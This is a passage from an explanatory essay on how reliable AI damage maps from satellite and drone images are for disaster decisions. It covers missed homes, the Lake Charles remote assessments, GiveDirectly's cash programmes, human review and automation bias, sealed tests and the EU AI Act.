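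The remedy is to visit some unmarked buildings at random and keep the results for training and testing. Under the cost rule, none of these visits is justified, because a 0.1% chance of averting a loss of 5,000 is worth only 5. But the rule includes only the loss averted at the visited address, and the visits also show what the map misses elsewhere. Visiting 500 unmarked buildings would cost 25,000, less than a tenth of the cost of inspecting the marked ones. As with any check sample, more of the visits should be in areas where misses are likely, such as the settlement.

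### Who is missed

Small homes are easier to miss at several steps. They cover fewer pixels, and footprint layers sometimes merge them with their neighbours into one outline. Microsoft's published totals for Jamaica leave out buildings under 50 square metres. Poorer households tend to live in smaller homes, so the maps probably miss their homes more often.

Homes missing from the footprint layer are harder to notice, because the usual check draws its sample from the same layer. Suppose an informal settlement has 2,000 homes, half of them damaged, and volunteers have mapped only 1,200, including 600 of the damaged ones. If the damage model finds 80% of the damaged homes that have a footprint, it marks 480 of the 1,000 damaged homes, a recall of 48%. The usual check would still give a recall of 80%. Checkers need to sample from the ground or the image instead, for example by choosing random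 points and examining the nearest building.

Cloud can hide rich and poor districts alike, and the danger is that people will treat "unknown" on the map as "undamaged" and not send inspectors. In Black River, Jamaica, an estimated 62% of the assessed buildings were damaged. Even if damage were only a third as common under the cloud, a hidden building would have about a 20% chance of being damaged, far above the 1% that justifies an inspection.

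Few studies have measured such gaps directly. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that people whose house was the only one hit on the street were at a disadvantage. The Turkish study had too few damaged health facilities to compare large buildings with small ones. The accuracy figures for the Jamaican maps are averages over whole areas, so they can't show whether the maps worked worse for small or informal homes.

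Comparing error rates between groups is not especially difficult. If recall is 80% for large homes and 65% for small ones, checking about 100 damaged homes of each kind would usually be enough to show the gap. Recall in each group matters most when the map guides aid, while agencies that use it to issue fines should compare how often they flag innocent owners in each group.

A cash programme in Togo provides an example of this kind of audit, although it chose recipients using mobile phone data rather than images. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, researchers used a household survey to find poor people whom the method had wrongly excluded. The method made 4% to 21% fewer such errors than paying everyone in selected villages, and it didn't unfairly disadvantage women or any ethnic, religious or age group. But it would have missed the roughly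 15% of households that had no mobile phone.

Past aid records can't simply replace such a survey, because a model trained to predict who received aid would reproduce racial gaps in approval. US research cited in the National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) found approval rates for recovery assistance of 13% for Black residents, 28% for Hispanic residents and 45% for White residents. These gaps are unrelated to maps, and differences in home ownership or insurance may explain part of them.

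### Repairable houses in Lake Charles

Hurricane Laura struck south-west Louisiana in August 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. FEMA replaced in-person damage assessments with remote ones, using drone images and "windshield" assessments, in which an inspector looks at a house from the street. The case shows what can happen when officials attach a drastic consequence to damage that nobody has examined up close, although it involved no AI or satellite map.

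According to the National Academies, the assessments classed too many properties in Lake Charles as substantially damaged, which left repairable houses "slated for demolition". Under US floodplain rules, a building is substantially damaged if repairing it would cost at least half of its market value. The difference between an estimate of 45% and one of 55% would be hard to judge from the air, but it can determine whether an owner may simply repair a house or has to bring it up to current flood rules.

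Owners who rebuilt because of the false alarms had to pay for a new building and also lost an exemption from newer rules on how high a house must stand above expected floodwater. The exemption covered only older houses, so the new ones had to meet elevation requirements more than 50% higher.

City officials eventually had local engineers reassess the houses to reverse the windshield results. The reassessment left damaged homes exposed for longer in a region where Hurricane Delta hit in October 2020 and heavy floods followed in May 2021. In retelling the case, *Now you see it, Now you don't* says that misread drone images caused repairable houses to be demolished. The National Academies' account, however, describes the houses only as slated for demolition, and it doesn't separate the drone errors from the windshield ones.

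The remote assessments also produced misses, since some Louisiana residents didn't receive FEMA money they were eligible for. Local officials later said they planned to stop using virtual inspections in future disasters. This evidence comes from panel discussions with people who worked in the region, not from a count of misjudged houses. In Alabama, where owners sent photographs of the damage, a FEMA representative and some local panellists disagreed sharply about whether remote documentation had helped or hindered claims.

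Officials who lose trust in remote assessment may also stop using it where it works well. For example, a city could use drone images to decide which streets to inspect first, even when those images can't justify a demolition.

### Cash for hurricane survivors

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives unconditional cash to poor households, has used Google's damage maps for a purpose where errors matter much less. After hurricanes hit Puerto Rico and Florida in autumn 2022, people labelled about 500 buildings in aerial photographs taken by NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency. Google's SKAI model then predicted damage for hundreds of thousands of other buildings. A second tool combined the results with poverty data to find census block groups, small areas used for US statistics, that were poor and badly damaged.

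GiveDirectly then sent an offer through Propel, whose app people use to manage food stamps. Users in the chosen areas could enrol in about three minutes, without proving that their homes were damaged. The charity paid more than $3.3 million to 4,748 households within weeks. After the hurricanes of 2017, it had needed seven months to find and pay 6,363 households. Only part of the speedup came from the map, because GiveDirectly had also replaced in-person sign-up and physical debit cards.

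Choosing whole areas makes errors on single buildings matter less. Since everyone who gets the offer has a low income, a payment to someone whose house is intact still does some good.

Even with a perfect map, a programme that pays only in the worst-hit area can miss many households with damaged homes. Suppose one block group has 500 poor households, 60% of them with damaged homes, and five others have 500 poor households each, 10% of them with damaged homes. Paying only in the first block group reaches 300 households with damaged homes and misses 250, or 45% of the total.

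Propel's app probably excludes more people than the map does. In *AI is being used to send some households impacted by Helene* (2024), Aoun Angueira reports that Propel served 5 million of the 22 million households receiving food stamps, or 23%. If a map finds 80% of the right areas and the app reaches 23% of eligible households there, about 18% of eligible households can get the offer. A perfect map would raise this to 23%, while doubling the app's reach would raise it to 37%. Undocumented immigrants, who can't get food stamps, and people without a smartphone would still be left out. After Hurricane Helene in 2024, many people in North Carolina had phones but no electricity or signal.

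*Cash as Recovery* (Hamilton, Stith and colleagues, 2025) evaluated the programme in North Carolina. The programme paid $1,000 each to 1,462 households in "high damage" block groups, mostly in Buncombe County, from October to December 2024. In June 2025 GiveDirectly paid $2,200 each to 639 households in five rural counties, to give heavily affected rural areas fairer access. This time it accepted any app user in those counties who had not already been paid, and trained about 20 community health workers to help people enrol.

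The rural counties may have been paid second because damage scattered along mountain valleys doesn't produce a high damage rate for a whole block group. Another possible reason is that United Way of Asheville and Buncombe County was one of the main funders of the earlier payments. The evaluation doesn't provide enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

A government would have less freedom to accept such errors. Chris Smith, who used to run FEMA's aid programme for individuals, told Aoun Angueira that public bodies have to account for how they provide assistance. Under the cost rule, a public agency's threshold will be higher because it loses some legitimacy as well as money when it pays the wrong household.

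### When a rough map beats a better survey

In *Better crisis data, faster recovery*, Qehaja argues for speed because governments have to decide within days which roads to reopen and where to start removing debris. UNDP's RAPIDA assessments can give them a first picture in that time. Qehaja argues that this speed need not reduce reliability, because drones, engineers and field reports improve the picture later. Those improvements can help a government redirect its debris trucks in the second week, but they can't reverse decisions such as demolishing a building.

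How much speed is worth depends on how quickly the avoidable loss disappears. If false alarms are cheap, a map on day one beats a survey on day 21 when

map's recall ÷ survey's recall > share of the avoidable loss still avoidable on day 21

With 60% recall for the map and 95% for the survey, acting on the map prevents more loss than waiting for the survey if less than 63% of the loss is still avoidable after the 20-day wait. If the avoidable loss halves at regular intervals, those intervals must be shorter than about 30 days. People trapped under rubble have far less time than that, so rescue teams should use the map. An unauthorised extension will still be there in a month, so a planning department should wait for the survey.

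Covering damaged roofs is a less obvious case. Suppose 1,000 homes in a town have damaged roofs. Each visit with a tarpaulin costs 100, and covering a damaged roof on day one prevents rain damage worth 2,000. Half of the homes marked on the map actually have damaged roofs, compared with 95% of those marked in the survey. The totals below exclude the cost of making the map or survey.

| Avoidable loss halves every | Net saving with the map, day 1 | Net saving with the survey, day 21 |
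|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 1,080,000 | 375,000 |
| 60 days | 1,080,000 | about 1,410,000 |

Acting on the map saves almost three times as much as the survey in the rainy season, but the survey saves more in a dry season. The town can also act on the map first and then do the survey. If the survey finds 95% of the 400 homes that the map missed, it adds about 150,000 to the saving in the rainy season and more in a dry one. The map seriously harms those 400 households only if the town has used all its tarpaulins by then or cancels the survey because it already has a map.

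Evidence from real programmes on the value of early aid is weak. In North Carolina, people paid in the first months described buying epilepsy medicine, food and a night in a hotel, while those paid in June more often caught up on bills and repairs. Hamilton and colleagues surveyed both groups in August 2025 and detected no difference in their finances, housing, food security or well-being. But the later group had received more than twice as much money, only two months before the survey, and lived in partly different counties. The early group also had no baseline survey. An August survey would also miss much of what the early money did, such as preventing hunger in November. GiveDirectly's *From lifesaving to stabilizing* (2026) concludes that early and late payments serve different purposes, which fits the interviews, but the survey cannot confirm it.

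In Jamaica, GiveDirectly consulted SKAI's assessments of Hurricane Melissa's damage when choosing seven communities for aid. Its first payments of about $650 went out 14 days after landfall. In *How we got $650 to 2,500+ families 14 days after Jamaica's storm* (2026), the charity reports that 94% of the recipients surveyed called the timing just right. It had aimed for five days but doubts faster payments would have sped up rebuilding, because the market for building materials wasn't working normally. The survey covered only people who had been paid. Most of them knew someone they thought eligible who had received nothing, usually because of missing documents, limited access to phones or expired sign-up links.

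A fast map saves time only if the steps after it are fast too. The first payments to households after Helene went out on 25 October 2024, about four weeks after the storm, although the mapping takes days. Cutting the mapping from two days to four hours would have made little difference to those households, but it could determine whether a rescue team that is ready to leave reaches people in time to save them.

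## When a change map can be relied on, and for which decisions

The usual argument for acting on a change map has four premises: the map scored well, the score measured what matters for the decision, the new place resembles the places in the test, and the remaining errors are acceptable. Any one can be false even if the other three are true. Suppose a vendor offers a town a damage map two days after an earthquake and reports a recall of 90% and a precision of 85%. The town wants to use it to decide which buildings its engineers should inspect first.

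### Did the map score well?

How far the town can trust the 90% depends on who held the test data. If the developer had both the images and the labels, it could have adjusted the model until it scored well. In a public competition, developers see the test images but not the labels. In a private test they see neither, and Cioppa and colleagues argue that this gives users the most reason to trust the score.

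The town should ask who ran the test and how many damaged buildings it included. If the model found 90 of 100 damaged buildings, the 95% confidence interval for recall is about 83% to 94%. If it found 9 of 10, the interval is about 60% to 98%. If the vendor can't answer, the town should treat the model as untested. The map's marks may still be useful, but the town shouldn't use the 90% recall figure in any calculation.

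### Did the score measure what the decision needs?

One way to check whether a change map can be relied on for a decision is to write its score out as a full sentence, such as "The map marked 90% of the buildings that two analysts, reading the same satellite image, judged to have a partly collapsed roof." Town officials want to know which buildings are dangerous, and those include blocks with crushed ground floors and intact roofs, which this score leaves out.

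*Now you see it, Now you don't*, the comparison of drone and satellite labels, recommends test data that match the intended use as closely as possible, and says developers should explain that use to non-technical decision-makers. Here the right check would be a small field sample that includes unmarked buildings.

If no engineer is free to do this, the town can limit its use of the map to what the score measured. The map can guide engineers to visibly collapsed buildings, but the town can't use it to declare the unmarked ones safe. Residents' calls and records of building types can help engineers look for hidden damage.

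### Does this place resemble the test?

Cioppa and colleagues conclude that predicting a model's performance on new data doesn't work well. They suggest that different places may need different methods, and that maps of seismic faults could help identify typical housing in high-risk regions. A town near a fault can prepare by testing models on past earthquakes that struck similar buildings.

After the earthquake, the most direct way to test the map is to check a random sample of local buildings, both marked and unmarked. Software that warns of unfamiliar scenes can help, but the lack of a warning is weak evidence that the map is right. If nobody can check a sample, the town should plan for the worst result from comparable disasters instead of the average. The U-Net tested on held-out disasters had a damage score of 0.80 overall but only 0.25 for the Sunda tsunami, so a coastal town should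 plan for a score near 0.25.

### Are the remaining errors affordable?

With the invented costs used earlier, the thresholds for acting were 1% for an inspection, 20% for an aid payment and 95% for a demolition without inspection. Whether precision is 10% or 85%, the town should inspect the marked buildings and shouldn't demolish any without inspection, so it doesn't need an exact figure for either decision. A local check matters more for aid payments, because paying everyone with a marked home would make sense at a precision of 40% but not at 10%.

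If nobody can estimate the costs, the safer choice is an action the town can undo, such as closing a building until an engineer arrives.

Even when all four premises hold, the argument leaves out the alternatives to using the map, such as waiting for a better survey. A poor map can be worth acting on if nothing better is available.

### The case for acting on an unchecked map

Rescue coordinators have to send their teams somewhere on the first day, with or without a map. Suppose a city has ten teams and 100 neighbourhoods, ten of which contain collapsed buildings. Teams sent at random would reach one of those ten on average. If the ten neighbourhoods that look worst on the map include three of the right ones, the teams reach three instead of one, even though the map is wrong about the other seven. Checking the map in the field first would delay the rescue by hours, which trapped people may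 not survive, and would occupy engineers who could be helping the rescuers.

Early maps can also speed up recovery. According to UN Global Pulse, the United Nations Development Programme used UNOSAT's maps after Hurricane Melissa to assess early recovery needs within days instead of weeks. The programme estimated that there were more than 4.8 million tonnes of debris in western Jamaica, about 480,000 truckloads, and the prime minister referred to the analysis in a briefing to Parliament. A government can start hiring trucks without knowing the condition of every house, and adjust the number of trucks as clearance proceeds.

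### The case for a local check first

Random dispatch is too low a baseline, because coordinators also have emergency calls, local knowledge and police reports. If these sources would lead teams to four of the ten neighbourhoods, teams following the map alone would reach only three. The map can still help if coordinators use it alongside the other sources, but they may neglect those sources because the map covers the whole city and looks precise.

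The errors may also be systematic. If a model misclassifies grey concrete roofs as rubble, most of the teams could go to the wrong district.

Urgency can justify skipping field checks, but it is a much weaker reason to skip checks against the image. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each building can label 300 in 50 minutes, which is less time than one round of work with HASTE's pixel-based method takes. Checking the image won't reveal hidden damage, but it should reveal larger errors, such as a district of intact roofs marked as destroyed or building outlines shifted by half a street.

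Another risk, according to *Now you see it, Now you don't*, is that staff will come to depend on a model and then reject its results halfway through an emergency. The agency would then have to move people from other work to read the images by hand, when it needs to make decisions quickly.

### Where the two sides disagree

People who want to act on change maps quickly usually have rescue or debris clearance in mind, while those who want the maps checked first are thinking of demolitions and refused claims. The two groups would probably agree on many of these decisions. Microsoft's own team, Robinson and colleagues, describes HASTE's maps as "prioritization aids" and not as a replacement for field validation.

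Acting on a change map can cause irreversible harm, such as the demolition of a house, but so can waiting for a better map when a rescue team loses hours. The decision depends on which would do more irreversible harm and on what people would use instead of the map, which may be nothing in a remote valley and a good inspection service in a city.

Releasing a rough map is easier to defend if a better one will replace it, but often none does. Of the eight main disaster maps compared earlier, four have no published accuracy figure, and only the Turkish check used any reports from the ground. An agency that releases an unchecked map should therefore name the person who will check it and set a date. If the date passes without a check, the agency should stop basing new decisions on the map.

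A quick check of the images is nearly always worth an hour's delay, except perhaps when rescue teams are ready to leave and have no other information. Agencies should have evidence from the ground before they decide to refuse aid, impose a fine or demolish a building.

### What human review can fix

Many mapping services have a person review the model's results, but the benefit depends on which buildings that person sees. Suppose a map marks 1,000 buildings, of which 700 are damaged, and misses another 300 damaged buildings. A reviewer who checks only the marked buildings can't find the missed ones. If the reviewer removes 270 of the 300 false alarms and mistakenly removes 35 correct marks, precision rises from 70% to 96%, but recall falls from 70% to about 67%.

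To find misses, the reviewer has to look at unmarked buildings. Suppose the 2,000 unmarked buildings with the highest scores include 150 of the 300 misses. If the reviewer recognises 80% of these, recall rises to about 79%. The other 150 are among buildings nobody has looked at, and the reviewer can estimate their number only by checking a random sample of those buildings.

Reviewers may also trust the map too much, which is called automation bias. If the reviewer in the example accepted the map's label for half of the marked buildings without really looking at them, the review would remove only about 135 false alarms and raise precision to about 81% instead of 96%.

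Manzini and colleagues' relabelling study of disaster imagery offers some indirect evidence of the same habit. Reviewers seemed to accept the existing labels they were shown. Those labels came from people, so the result doesn't show how analysts treat a model's output, which they might trust more or less than a student volunteer's labels.

The design of the review can make over-reliance more or less likely. The volunteers in Venezuela, for example, could not reject a mark outright. A better design mixes marked and unmarked buildings, hides the model's label until the reviewer has answered, and allows "undamaged" as an answer.

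An agency can measure over-reliance on the map by adding false damage marks to 50 buildings that it knows are undamaged. If the reviewer rejects 30 of them, the review catches about 60% of false alarms, with a 95% confidence interval of 46% to 72%. This estimate assumes the planted marks are about as hard to judge as the map's real false alarms. The agency has to remove any remaining planted marks before it releases the map.

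*Now you see it, Now you don't* recommends treating the software and the people who use it as a single system, and studying how its results affect decisions and outcomes. So for a reviewed map, the relevant error rates are those measured after review.

### What a map should carry

A user can check the four premises only if the map comes with the necessary information. The table gives an example of this information for an invented map of a town with 31,000 buildings.

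| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Image dates | Before: 3 March 2025. After: 12 May 2026, two days after the earthquake |
| Meaning of a mark | At least part of the roof has collapsed |
| Unknown | 4,000 buildings under cloud, shown in grey |
| Marked buildings | 3,000 of the 27,000 visible ones |
| Precision | 77% (95% range 70% to 83%) |
| Recall | 83% (roughly 70% to 90%) |
| Source of reference data | Two people labelled 150 marked and 300 unmarked buildings, chosen at random, from the same image without seeing the map |
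| Estimated total | 2,800 visible buildings with collapsed roofs (2,400 to 3,200) |
| Suitable uses | Choosing where to inspect first |
| Unsuitable uses | Deciding that a building is safe, or refusing aid |

Existing guidance covers parts of this list. The emergency mappers' working group, IWG-SEM, asks mappers to warn users about hidden damage. It lets them split the "damaged" class into minor and major damage only when they have images with a resolution of about 10 centimetres, because its tests showed low accuracy for the milder grades. But in its damage chapter, the group doesn't ask mappers to give error rates with each map. Its general guide, *Emergency Mapping Guidelines*, has a section on qualification levels and self-assessment, but a well-qualified team can still produce a poor map from a hazy image.

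HASTE comes closer to the full list, with an "unknown" class, intervals and error rates, though the error rates usually come from image readings. When several satellite images covered the same building in Venezuela, Robinson and colleagues also recorded any disagreement between the images so that reviewers could recheck the building. *Now you see it, Now you don't* argues that a single label from a single view is inappropriate and that a model's output should reflect how much labels vary between views. Recording disagreements partly meets this recommendation.

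Maps also need clear names for doubtful cases. Cioppa and colleagues propose a "potentially damaged" class as an alternative to IWG-SEM's "possibly damaged" class. It covers buildings near debris or near a damaged neighbour, partly to include collapses hidden under intact roofs. This would help engineers plan where to inspect for hidden damage. But many of these buildings may be intact, so they shouldn't be counted in a damage total. Neither class should include buildings under cloud, because there is no evidence about their condition.

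### Sealed tests

Error rates from a developer's own test are hard for a buyer to trust. Cioppa and colleagues suggest running a damage-mapping competition like a sealed exam, an idea they take from Cruz and Aji. Developers would submit their finished systems before the exam and couldn't change them afterwards. An independent body would then run all the systems on new images with the same software, and publish the images, labels and code after scoring.

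For purchases, they describe a stricter arrangement that uses "golden samples", labelled images that an independent party holds and never releases, even after the test. The drawback is that outside researchers can't check the result.

The independent party also has to limit how often it reports scores, because developers can learn a little about the hidden labels from each one. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning contest, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks, and they acknowledged that developers might have fitted their systems to those tasks.

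Many organisations buy AI systems on the basis of public benchmarks or the vendor's own demonstration. Cioppa and colleagues consider this the most dangerous arrangement because it rewards vendors for tuning their models to the test. A city could do better at moderate cost by keeping secret the inspection results for 1,000 of its own buildings, some changed and some not, and having each bidder's finished model map those buildings.

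Disaster agencies would find this harder, since they need labelled images from several disasters. Their hidden samples also run out. Releasing old samples helps developers improve their models, but agencies then have to pay for new samples.

A sealed test gives good evidence that a model's score is genuine, but not that the score is relevant to the decision or will hold in the next disaster. A platform such as HASTE has no finished model to submit, because an analyst trains a new one after each disaster. A fair test would have to give the analyst an unfamiliar scene and a time limit, and score the map that the analyst and the platform produce together.

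### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places special duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III list includes some decisions about public benefits and emergency services, so whether these duties apply to a damage map depends on the map's intended use. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give examples, although the final wording may differ.

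For benefits, the list covers systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to judge people's eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The guidelines mention housing benefits and social assistance but not disaster aid. They define essential benefits as those that people need to participate fully in society or improve their standard of living, which would probably include a payment to a family that has lost its home.

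A system can still be high-risk when a person makes the final decision. In one of the European Commission's examples, software flags suspicious applications and a case handler investigates them. The system is high-risk because a flag can delay a payment or lead to a refusal. If an authority used damage scores to pick out doubtful claims, its system would probably be high-risk too.

It is less clear how the rules apply when aid is offered to whole areas. The guidelines exclude systems that only identify people who may need preventive care, provided the results don't influence who gets it. If a government offered cash only in neighbourhoods that a map showed as badly damaged, the map would determine who could get it, so the system would probably count as high-risk. A charity that chose areas for its own programme probably wouldn't be covered unless it was acting for a public authority.

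The list also includes systems for dispatching emergency services or prioritising calls for them, and the guidelines say these services may include search and rescue. For example, a wildfire system that clearly recommends where to send staff is high-risk, even though people make the decision. A system that shows a commander where casualties are, without ranking them, is exempt because it only organises existing facts.

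A ranked list of buildings to search resembles the wildfire system. A plain damage map is more like the commander's display, but the exemption may not apply to it because its damage scores are a model's estimates rather than existing facts.

Neither category explicitly includes property tax or planning enforcement. The Act has a separate category for law enforcement, which includes tools for assessing the reliability of evidence in criminal cases or the risk that a person will offend. Software that marks a new roof doesn't clearly fit either description. The Act may therefore impose fewer duties when change maps are used for demolition orders, their most drastic use, than when they are used for aid payments. Owners would have to rely mainly on other protections, such as national planning law and the right to appeal.

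The duties for systems on this list apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. The original date was 2 August 2026. Some systems already on the market by the new date will get a grace period, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Technical standards are also late. By October 2026, only one of the official standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management at AI providers.

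One of the duties is human oversight, which Article 14 sets out (text published by activeMind.legal). The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to interpret its output correctly and to disregard or override it, and they must remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this bias in the Act. One difficulty is that both the developer and the agency can contribute to it. For example, the developer might design a misleading display, or the agency might set a review quota that leaves ten seconds for each building.

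Compliance will be hard to prove. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) points out that traditional tests can't easily show whether oversight is effective. A written instruction to beware of automation bias is weak evidence that it is, but a test with planted errors would show how many mistakes reviewers catch. The paper lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules on human involvement.

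### Minimum evidence for each use

No single accuracy score makes a map suitable for every decision. UN Global Pulse's minimum similarity score of 0.8 may be reasonable for deciding which districts need help first, but it is almost irrelevant to deciding whether one family should receive aid.

The minimum evidence requirements below follow from the consequences of errors and the limits of overhead images described earlier. They are stricter than the AI Act's requirements in some places, especially for penalties.

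| Use | Minimum evidence | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting priorities in the first days | Image dates, unknown areas clearly shown, and a quick image check of marked and unmarked buildings in this scene | Use the map only alongside calls and local reports, and set a date for a check |
| Setting priorities for routine city inspections | Precision from recent inspections, and a random check of unmarked buildings | Start with a small round of inspections and measure both |
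| Estimating totals | A probability sample that includes unmarked buildings, an interval, and field visits if hidden damage matters | Publish a wide range and label it "visible change only" |
| Deciding eligibility for aid | Error rates from field data for different groups and housing types, a way for people in unmarked homes to apply, and a person with the time and authority to overrule the map | Use the map to invite applications or speed up payments, never to refuse them |
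| Imposing fines or ordering demolitions | A site inspection, the permit file and the owner's reply | Send an inspector and impose no penalty |
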